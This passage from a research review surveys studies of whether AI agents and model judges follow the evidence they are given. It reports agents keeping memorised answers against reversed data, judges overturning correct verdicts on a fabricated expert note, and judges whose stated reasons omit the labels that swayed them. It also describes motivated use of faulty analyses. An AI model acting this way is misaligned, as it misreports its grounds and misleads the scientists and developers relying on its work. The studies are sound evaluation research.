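Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a correct answer only if the agent also passes matching runs in which the evidence is withdrawn or reversed. The agent must follow the reversed evidence, and after a withdrawal it must either change its answer or state that the data are insufficient to decide.

The agents ran the endothelial question 16 times with each version of the data. Claude Haiku 4.5's three runs reported that the data without PECAM1 could not decide the question, and answered PAX7 after the swap. Two GPT-5.6-Terra runs also answered PAX7 after the swap, but did not report that the data without PECAM1 was insufficient. The other 11 runs answered PECAM1 with every version of the data. Accuracy on the original data was 100 per cent, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 19 per cent (3 of 16 runs).

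The table gives the results for all 18 questions. Biomni is a scaffold built for biology research, which here ran Claude Sonnet 5.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Said withdrawn data could not decide | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
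| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni | 100% | – | 28% | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models run in Claude Code averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the data, 83 per cent without it and 41 per cent on evidence-grounded accuracy. When the data were reversed, the models gave the answer that the reversed data supported in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. Shuffling the data changed their answers no more often than running the models again, so the changes after reversal were responses to the evidence.

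The agents often noticed that evidence was missing. Their average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100 after it was withdrawn, and in 35 per cent of the Claude runs the agent said that the data couldn't determine the answer. But in 84 per cent of those runs, it still gave the original answer.

Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because, after evidence was withdrawn, it often changed its answer without saying that any was missing. A stricter version of the measure requires agents to say this, and all of them score between 17 and 28 per cent on it. The ranking is also uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals for following reversed data overlap, running from 39 to 80 per cent for Opus and from 52 to 91 per cent for Haiku.

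The sample of 18 questions from 13 studies is small and unusual. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be settled by a single statistic on the supplied data, and Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data did not support the official answer.

### What a forced choice hides

The agents had to pick one of the listed options, so an agent that knew the evidence was missing could not say so in its answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57 per cent of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. After a withdrawal, the share of credit they received for the original answer dropped from 77 to 31 per cent. One question was about the type of cell in which the gene TMPRSS2 is active. Without the extra option, Sonnet 5 noticed that the gene was missing but still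 picked the original cell type, calling its answer a "low-confidence extrapolation". It declined to answer when the option was added.

The forced choice also makes the withdrawal test harder to interpret. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for PECAM1 but leaves the evidence against the other three genes. If one of the four options must be right and the data rule out those three, an agent that chooses PECAM1 by elimination has still used the data. The reversed data don't have this problem, because they support a different option.

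Models sometimes fail to abstain even when they are allowed to. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. In 46 of the puzzles, the researchers could delete a sentence containing the only example of a word needed to answer some question, such as *hoti*, the Pali for "is". They told three leading models to abstain if information was missing, but the models rarely did and often still answered correctly. The models may have known the language or the published puzzle, or worked out the missing word from related forms, which could remain in the puzzle because the researchers treated each word as a separate unit.

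In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex answer questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They also had it analyse copies in which they had shuffled each column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. For five datasets, the agent's answers were clearly affirmative and easy to distinguish from its answers about the shuffled copies. For a sixth, about schools, it leaned towards yes with an average of 56, but its answers overlapped too much with those for the shuffled data to count as a finding. It leaned towards no on the other five. This control shows whether an agent's conclusions depend on the data on average, but not whether a particular answer does.

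### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them properly or because it already has an answer. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data with a code such as G21386, but left the numbers in the data unchanged. The table shows the averages for the three Claude models.

| Measure | Real names | Hidden names |
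|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could therefore do the analysis. With the names hidden, they could no longer recall the answer, and they followed the reversed data almost every time. The two GPT-5.6 models changed in the same way. Withdrawal improved less because the agents still used elimination, finding that three coded genes did not fit and choosing the one that was missing.

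This is good evidence that prior knowledge competes with the data, but hiding the gene names removes both the remembered answer and any good reason to doubt the swapped data. An agent that doesn't know which gene is which can't recognise that the data contradict established biology. Names also carry useful information. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), language models that saw five examples made numerical predictions with an error about 9 percentage points lower when the variables had their correct names than when they had none.

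Across the 18 questions, the Claude agents followed reversed data in 62 per cent of runs where the model had answered correctly without data, and in 57 per cent of the other runs. If memory were the only obstacle, the first figure should be lower. But only three questions were hard to answer without data, so this comparison depends on very few items.

Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, also hid names, and found that the effect of hiding them depends on how much evidence the prompt contains. In one set of 147 questions, the prompt gave little more than a name and a list of candidate genes. Claude Opus 5 got 74 per cent right with the name and 8 per cent without it, about the same as guessing. In 96 questions that came with a relevant passage from a paper, it scored 99 per cent with or without the names. As the researchers blacked out more of the passage, hiding the names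 began to lower the score, and the drop reached 13.5 points when the whole passage was gone.

Brilli and Georgila also show that deleting the evidence is a poor test of whether a model uses it. Opus 5 predicted whether drug programmes would advance beyond the second phase of clinical trials, using a file of genetic evidence about each one. Its accuracy was 78 per cent with the file and 84 per cent without it. Deleting the file also changed the length and format of the prompt, so the rise does not prove that the model had ignored the file. Memory is a plausible source of the correct answers, because the model could also state the recorded outcomes when asked directly. Zhang and Li's edits are less open to this objection, since they leave the prompt and nearly all of the data unchanged.

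### When an agent should distrust the data

Keeping an answer that the data contradict can be sound. Suppose an agent thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a file has the labels of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped, and one in 10,000 that PAX7 really is the endothelial marker. After seeing the reversed data, it has two explanations to compare:

labels swapped, PECAM1 is the marker: 0.001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.001

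labels correct, PAX7 is the marker: 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

The odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of PECAM1, so the agent should keep its answer. But it should also be about 91 per cent sure that the file is faulty, and any scientist would want to know that. The agent should also keep its answer because the question is about which marker researchers "used", and editing the file doesn't change what they did.

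Sonnet 5 came close to this standard on a question about RHO, a gene active in the rod cells of the eye. Zhang and Li had moved the gene's values to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 found the high values there, correctly concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". The run still counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

An agent that discounts a result should at least state its doubt, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, although only 13 per cent of them claimed that the data fully supported it. Implausible data can't fully explain why agents kept the original answer. When the reversal only changed the proportions of different cell types, which would not look strange to a biologist, the agents followed it in 67 per cent of runs, hardly more than the overall 61 per cent.

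An agent should also treat welcome and unwelcome results alike. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested this by giving four agents medical records that were identical except for the exposure's label, which was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X". The agents had to judge whether the exposure caused throat cancer. Beforehand, all four considered alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

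In one set of records the exposure was harmful, but an agent could make the harm look smaller by wrongly adjusting for clinic visits and medication that came after the exposure. GLM-5.2 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 72 per cent of the vaccine runs and 40 per cent of the alcohol runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 66 and 6 per cent. In a second set the exposure had no effect, and the same mistake made it look harmful. GLM-5.2 made the mistake in 20 per cent of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs, and Claude never made it.

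GLM-5.2 used the same faulty adjustment more often for the exposure where it gave the expected result. Different priors can justify different conclusions about alcohol and vaccines, but not this difference in method. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the faulty analysis in either set, so an agent can have strong priors and still apply the same rule to both exposures.

### What the graders rewarded

Zhang and Li also examined how evaluators scored these runs. They calculated the probability that an evaluator would score a run higher if it followed the reversed data than if it didn't, counting ties as half. This probability should be near 1 for a good evaluator, and 0.5 means no preference.

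| Evaluator | Ordinary instructions | Told to grade grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.11 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The benchmark's low figure is nearly automatic, because its answer key still lists PECAM1 after the swap. The judges could have done better, since they read a condensed trace of each run, but they were also given the original key and weren't told that the data might have changed. The result shows that a judge with an answer key mostly grades agreement with the key. It doesn't show that benchmarks usually penalise good analysis, because they don't normally contain reversed data.

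Missing data are a more realistic problem. One question asked which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay, and the researchers removed the samples with deep decay. Agents in all three scaffolds reported that there were no such samples, then named VCAM1 because of its known function. The benchmark gave each agent full marks, and the Opus judge gave each 7 out of 10. When instructed to require support from the agent's own analysis as well as a match with the key, the judge gave each 3 out of 10.

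The new instructions did not make the judges noticeably less stable on intact data, but they only partly corrected the credit for answers given after a withdrawal. The "insufficient" option, by contrast, more than halved the credit after a withdrawal but did little for reversed data, where credit for the original answer fell only from 30 to 21 per cent. This is expected, because reversed data are sufficient to support an answer.

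A third repair was for problems with numerical answers. Zhang and Li tested four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, on which agents could get little help from memory. On one, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups, and −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times, as an agent that ignored the swap would have. The researchers instead checked whether an agent's answer changed as the true value did. The Claude models passed this check 53 per cent of the time. When they repeated the analysis on unchanged data, their answers agreed about as often (47 per cent), so the agents' main problem here seems to have been imprecise analysis.

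### Memory against supplied text

Researchers have studied the same competition in a simpler form by giving a model a sentence or passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time, whereas Jian Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that models followed the text about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how the texts were made. Longpre's team replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name, while Xie's team used passages written to support the false answer.

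Jeripity Venkata then asked five models questions such as who directed a particular film, and gave them a sentence naming the wrong person with each question. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong name.

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
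| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, every model gave the wrong name essentially every time. After stating its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95 per cent of obscure subjects but 72 per cent of well-known ones.

These models accepted a single false sentence more readily than Zhang and Li's agents followed a reversed dataset. One likely reason is that the sentence states an answer, while an agent has to work out what a dataset implies and can explain away the result.

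Telling a model which source to use doesn't guarantee that it will use only that source. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage, and all of them did worse when the passage contradicted their own knowledge. The largest drop was about 31 points, for GPT-5.2. The passage also affected GPT-5.2's answers when it was told to use only its own knowledge. It scored 89 per cent when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 34 per cent when a plausible passage contradicted it.

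A model that relies on the text it is given can answer wrongly when that text is false. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models with news-style passages containing false answers. GPT-5.1 adopted 43 per cent of the false answers about events before its training ended and 92 per cent of those about later events, where it had little knowledge to contradict them. Instructing it to check the passage's reliability, and then either answer from the passage or abstain, raised the rate for earlier events to 75 per cent. The prompt combined the check with an instruction to prefer the passage, and that instruction overrode answers the model had previously got right.

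How much a model relies on memory depends partly on how its input is written. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models and found that larger ones relied more on memorised facts, but that rewording the question could shift a model's reliance by tens of percentage points. The roles of a model's internal components can also change. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the components that most favoured the supplied text when it was a bare false statement had the opposite effect when it was a coherent passage.

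Zhang and Li's figure of 61 per cent may depend on their prompt in the same way. They did not test an instruction to put the data above prior knowledge. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that such an instruction could make agents follow reversed data much more often, and Lai and Huang's results suggest that it would also make them accept a corrupted file.

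## Do automated evaluators follow the evidence they gather?

Developers use models to grade other models mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that human graders often disagree, and that older automatic measures, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended tasks. A language model can apply written criteria to as many answers as a developer can pay for. Developers use its verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training, so a judge's systematic errors can affect later models.

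The argument for agentic judges, which can check work with tools, is that they should base their verdicts on the evidence they gather. But a judge may favour one verdict before it gathers any, because it has seen an earlier reviewer's verdict, an earlier score or a label saying who wrote the answer, or because it has formed a quick first impression. Zhang and Li's judges had an answer key, and mostly rewarded agreement with it even after the data had changed. Other researchers have measured how much a hint alone changes the verdict by adding a false or irrelevant one while keeping the graded work the same.

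### A false verdict from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four agentic judges records of other agents' work from five datasets. The agents had organised files, changed databases, researched questions on the web, worked in a command line or fixed software bugs, and the researchers knew which of them had succeeded. Each judge graded about 980 items, then graded them again with a made-up note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note's verdict was therefore correct only when the judge's first verdict had been wrong.

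| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75% |

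The paper's headline figure is that the note overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts. This matches Opus's average when all five datasets count equally. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and lost the most accuracy with it. The rates also varied widely between datasets. The note overturned 3 per cent of Sonnet's correct verdicts on bug fixes and 27 per cent on web research, and it overturned 36 of Qwen3's 47 correct verdicts on databases.

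The judges' own evidence still had some influence. All four switched 1.5 to 3 times as often when their first verdict was wrong as when it was right. A judge that simply copied the note would have switched equally often in both cases. Wrong verdicts probably also came from harder items, where a judge has less reason to be sure.

On four of the five datasets, notes claiming that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming that it had succeeded. For web research, the rates were 53 and 14 per cent. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because work fails if it misses a single requirement. A judge can therefore refute a false claim of success by finding one fault, but must check every requirement to refute a false claim of failure.

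### How the judges reached the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three types by comparing each judge's traces with and without the note.

In over-trust, the judge gathers the right evidence, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it. One agent had to add 200 customers to a database. With or without the note, the judge queried the database and found all 200 rows correctly filled in. It passed the work with a confidence of 0.99 when it had no note, but with the note it failed the work despite calling the database evidence clear, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

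Over-trust also includes cases where a judge reinterprets a fact. An agent that had to identify five East Asian string instruments in the Metropolitan Museum's collection called an erhu a "huqin", the name of the family that erhus belong to. The judge looked this up both with and without the note. It accepted the broader name in two of three runs without the note, but rejected it as incorrect in all three runs with the note.

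In hallucination, the judge invents a reason for its verdict. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that every file was in the right place. After seeing the note, the judge failed the work because it decided that the real test probably looked in a different folder, although nothing in its observations supported this.

In under-investigation, the judge stops before making the decisive check. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note saying that the work was complete, the judge made 30 tool calls, found 240,124 current salaries in the real table and gave the work 25 out of 100. With the note, it made 11 calls, never queried the real table and gave the work 95.

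Three language models voted on the type of each harmful change in a subset of the items. They classified 75 per cent of Opus's changes and 67 per cent of Sonnet's as over-trust, while the two open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly across the three types. (The paper calls the judge Opus 4.6 in two passages about this analysis, probably by mistake, since the method section and the results name Opus 4.7.)

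Three people also labelled 97 of the changes without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73 per cent to over-trust, 18 per cent to under-investigation and 9 per cent to hallucination. The models' vote matched theirs in 74 per cent of cases, but it attributed 26 changes to hallucination and theirs only nine. One of the three models, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the people in only 34 per cent of cases, about as often as guessing would. Over-trust is therefore very likely the most common type, but the models' figures for hallucination are probably too high.

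The two Claude judges were more likely to abandon a correct verdict in longer investigations, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23 between the number of turns and a change of verdict. The correlations for the other two judges were negative. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not solve the problem, but the correlation is weak evidence for this because nobody controlled how long a judge investigated. A judge whose evidence contradicts the note has a reason to keep checking, as the judge of the 200 customers did when it recounted the rows. Difficult items may also take longer and leave a judge less certain.

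### Is this confirmation bias or deference?

Brown and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, which usually means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis. That describes the judge that stopped at 12 employees and the one that changed its assessment of the word "huqin". The judge of the customer database instead deferred to an expert. It looked for the decisive evidence, read it correctly and stated which verdict the evidence supported, but then gave the expert's opinion more weight. Over-trust includes both confirmation bias and deference, so its share doesn't show how common each one is.

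The note's apparent source matters, which suggests that deference explains much of the effect. In a related test with Sonnet, a claim attributed to a human expert changed the judge's assessment about twice as much as one attributed to another model. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, likewise found that models conform more to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to other models' answers, even when the experts are wrong. But authority can't be the whole explanation, because a hesitant remark that claimed no expertise still overturned 8 per cent of correct verdicts across the four judges, compared with 26 per cent for the confident note, although ordinary variation between runs may account for some of those changes.

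Deferring to a real expert can be the right choice. Suppose that a judge is right 75 per cent of the time, an expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the judge is right are

(0.75 × 0.10) ÷ (0.25 × 0.90) = 1/3

which is a probability of 0.25. A judge with no other information should adopt this expert's verdict every time. Sonnet switched in only 11 per cent of the cases where it had been right and 33 per cent of those where it had been wrong, so it would be deferring to such an expert too little.

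A judge with strong evidence of its own should defer much less. In the database example, the judge's probability that the work had succeeded fell from 0.99 to 0.30. The odds went from 99:1 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of about 1/231, or −24 decibans. An expert's disagreement justifies a change that large only if the expert is right 99.6 per cent of the time. If the expert is right 95 per cent of the time, the probability should have fallen to about 0.84. Kumaran and colleagues found that models also overweighted opposing advice on much simpler questions, giving it more than twice the weight they should have.

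The expert might still have noticed a requirement that the judge missed. That possibility is a good reason to reread the task and look for one, but not to fail work that meets every requirement the judge can find.

### What the note got right

When the judge's first verdict had been wrong, the note sometimes led to a better investigation. One agent claimed the film *Fanny and Alexander* was on a list of the director Ari Aster's favourites, but the web page with the list was blocked. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note saying the work had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list. By the models' vote, 33 per cent of corrections came from a new check like this and 38 per cent from reconsidering evidence the judge already had. In the other 29 per cent, the judge deferred to the note and happened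 to be right.

A safeguard that makes a judge ignore notes therefore has a cost. Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on Sonnet.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Longer guide based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
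| Second review of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The starting rate of 18 per cent differs from the 11 per cent in the full count for Sonnet, so the table is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating how often the problem occurs. Requiring evidence probably helped so little because a judge that over-trusts an expert already has the evidence.

Whether the one-line instruction improves accuracy depends on how often the notes are right. Let q be the share of notes contradicting the judge that turn out to be correct. If the rates in the table stay the same, such notes change the judge's accuracy by

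0.30q − 0.18(1 − q) without the instruction, and

0.12q − 0.05(1 − q) with it.

The two are equal when q is about 0.42. In the experiment, a contradicting note was right only when Sonnet was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time, so the instruction helped. With the expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, q would be 0.75, and the instruction would cut the accuracy gain from 18 percentage points to 8. A developer who knows where the notes come from can estimate q, but a judge reading an unexplained note usually can't. Brown and colleagues also expect the instruction to work less well in practice, because they wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

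### Scores from an earlier round

An earlier grade can influence a judge even if nobody presents it as an expert's opinion. Some software has a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, and may leave the previous score in the judge's input. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect with 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge read that the text was a revision and saw an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The texts never changed. The researchers made 192,000 calls, so they measured each judge's average score on these texts precisely, but 20 texts are weaker evidence of how the judges would score other texts.

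Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Scores for code reviews hardly changed, but scores for the other kinds of text fell by about 0.3 points.

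The earlier score deserved little weight because it described a previous version of the text, and the judge could read the current one. GPT-4.1 did not always treat the earlier score as evidence. On one piece of creative writing, its average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when it read only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. It responded almost identically to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, although 1.0 is much stronger evidence of a poor text. On one of the summaries, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score.

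The same researchers examined 441 messages that people had given one of three labels for compliance with a messaging company's rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 22 per cent of these correctly when it saw only the message, but 11 per cent when it also saw the classifier's wrong label. For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label they had chosen. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 68 per cent, and 17 of its 167 correct answers (10 per cent) changed to the label it had been shown.

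However, it would have been sensible for GPT-4.1 to give an earlier label some weight. Without a label, it was right about only 49 per cent of the 441 messages, about the same as the old classifier. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measured the harm they do but not the benefit of correct ones.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier results eliminated the average loss of accuracy on the messages. The same warning did not help on the one summary where the researchers tested it. The earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating of that summary by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

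### Labels that the reasons leave out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's written reasons reveal such influences. Six older judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and briefly explained each choice. The researchers attached invented labels to each pair, such as "educated" and "uneducated" author, and then swapped them. The verdict shift is the resulting change in how often the judge chose the first text.

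Across all labels and judges, the average shift was 18 percentage points for answers and 23 for stories. The judges mentioned the label in 10 per cent of their reasons for answers and 2 per cent of those for stories. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
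| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Answers | −3 | 46% |

Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little effect, with shifts of at most 6 and 8 points respectively. Some of the other labels could be relevant to a factual answer, since an answer written in 1950 may be out of date, but knowing when a story was written is little help in judging its quality.

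A judge can mention a label rarely and still report its reasons accurately. If the label changes 18 per cent of verdicts, it needs to appear in only about 18 per cent of the judge's explanations. By this standard, the average for factual answers is too low, but not drastically so. The stories provide much stronger evidence that judges leave out their real reasons, particularly Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points without a single mention. Judges can also mention things that have little effect on them. Qwen3 often mentioned an author's ethnicity, though the ethnicity hardly changed its verdicts.

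### Are the reasons made up afterwards?

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, checked whether a judge's reasons changed when its verdict stayed the same. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers hid the labels identifying the kind of system that had written each summary, showed them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with a meaningless badge.

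The judges' choices were split fairly evenly when the labels were hidden, but three of the five judges chose the summary labelled as a language model's every time the labels were shown. If they were relying on the labels' content, swapping the labels should have reversed their preferences, but it did not. Adding labels clearly affected the verdicts, but these results don't establish how.

Even when swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, the judges' explanations differed greatly from those they gave with the labels hidden. The paper reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical. Distances that large would make the explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible for texts about the same summaries, so the figure may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. A change in wording also doesn't necessarily mean that the judge invented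 its explanation. Stronger evidence is that Mistral's explanations matched the label's stereotype in about 43 per cent of these cases, compared with 25 to 35 per cent for Llama and at most about 10 per cent for the other three models.

The researchers also revealed the correct labels after the judges had given verdicts based on swapped ones. The judges then changed 75 to 85 per cent of their verdicts, though being told that the labels were wrong may have suggested that the verdicts were wrong too. When the judges had to write notes quoting the texts, and then score the summaries from those notes without editing the notes, they changed only 5 to 22 per cent. But with this method they called 82 to 94 per cent of the pairs ties when the labels were hidden. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but this doesn't show that the method can recognise a better summary when there is one.

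A judge can also choose an answer before it gives reasons. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that often state a choice and then explain it. They switched to the other choice while reasoning on at most 5.5 per cent of pairs, though an unchanged choice does not prove that the reasoning was an after-the-fact justification. Written reasons seem to help more when they come before the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that many judges became less consistent without them, although a few of the strongest did as well or slightly better.

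Judges can also fail to use what they recognise when nobody has given them a hint. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset, each with evidence that the dataset classed as conflicting. The instructions explained when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples, yet the judges declared 21 to 48 per cent of the claims supported or refuted. For example, a panel of three models declared the claim that face masks cause hypoxia refuted, with a confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time.

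Xu then asked the judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two judges gave answers reliable enough to analyse. They reported a conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had wrongly treated as one-sided, but in fewer than 12 per cent of the claims where a one-sided verdict was correct. The judges also gave one-sided verdicts about as often when the evidence was too thin to decide as when it conflicted. Part of the problem may therefore be a general tendency to give a verdict even when the evidence doesn't support one, as the agents did when they named a gene missing from their data.

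## Which changes make models follow the evidence more closely?

Telling a model what to do is the easiest remedy, but the results so far are mixed. The opposites prompt that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, and then trained into models, helped reasoning models find hidden rules, but a one-line warning to a judge made it ignore correct notes as well as false ones. Other researchers have changed the record an agent keeps, the examples a model learns from, or the procedure for testing a hypothesis. These changes may improve the model's judgement or only make it easier to inspect.

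### A register of hypotheses

Takahara and Mizoguchi, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026), gave a research agent a register that ties every change of belief to a piece of evidence. They call the system the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, and it works like this:

1. The agent enters a hypothesis, an observation that would test it, and a prior with a written reason.
2. It runs a test with its ordinary tools.
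3. It attaches the result to the hypothesis, marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability with a reason. If the result comes from a calculation or analysis, the software accepts the new probability only when the agent also certifies that the result is trustworthy and supplies a diagnostic check.
4. The agent can mark the hypothesis "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but must say why.

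The register keeps every entry, so a reader can follow a hypothesis from its prior to its verdict. In one run, the agent lowered a hypothesis from a prior of 0.35 to 0.16 after a piece of evidence, which implies a weight of about −4.5 decibans for that evidence.

The agent used GPT-5.5 to investigate which crystal structures a simulation of atomic forces favours in three families of compounds, and why. A second agent had the same model and simulation tools but worked by making and revising a plan. Over three runs, 83 per cent of the planning agent's classified steps were tests, and none updated a belief. The agent with the register usually updated a belief straight after collecting evidence. Much of this difference comes from the design, because the agent with the register had to enter a new probability and the planning agent did not. The comparison covers the agents' steps but not whether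 their conclusions were right, so the planning agent may have learned just as much from its tests.

Supported and refuted hypotheses started with similar priors but ended with very different probabilities. The thresholds guarantee that gap, so the hypotheses that crossed 0.5 are more informative. One about double perovskites rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, while a textbook explanation for the same compounds fell from 0.50 to 0.14. But every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 stayed above 0.5 and ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested its high-prior hypotheses severely enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones had an average prior of 0.81, which already meets the threshold for support.

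The register can't settle this, because the agent supplies every probability in it and decides which results to trust. The colleague with the favourite drug could fill it in without breaking a rule. Starting from a probability of 0.8, a team that gives each failed trial its proper likelihood ratio of 1/4 reaches 0.2 after two trials and can then mark the drug's hypothesis "refuted", while the colleague, who uses 1/2, needs four trials to get there. Someone else can calculate the ratio from the probabilities recorded in the register and dispute it, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor to do so.

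Weaker models also used the register less fully. GPT-5.4 mini left 36 per cent of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of them.

### Hypotheses that can fail a prediction

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for the agent to interpret a result too favorably to a hypothesis. It expresses each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others, with an equation for each effect. The agent keeps several rival models, six in the full version. Before each experiment, it records what every model predicts, and it picks the experiment on which the predictions differ most.

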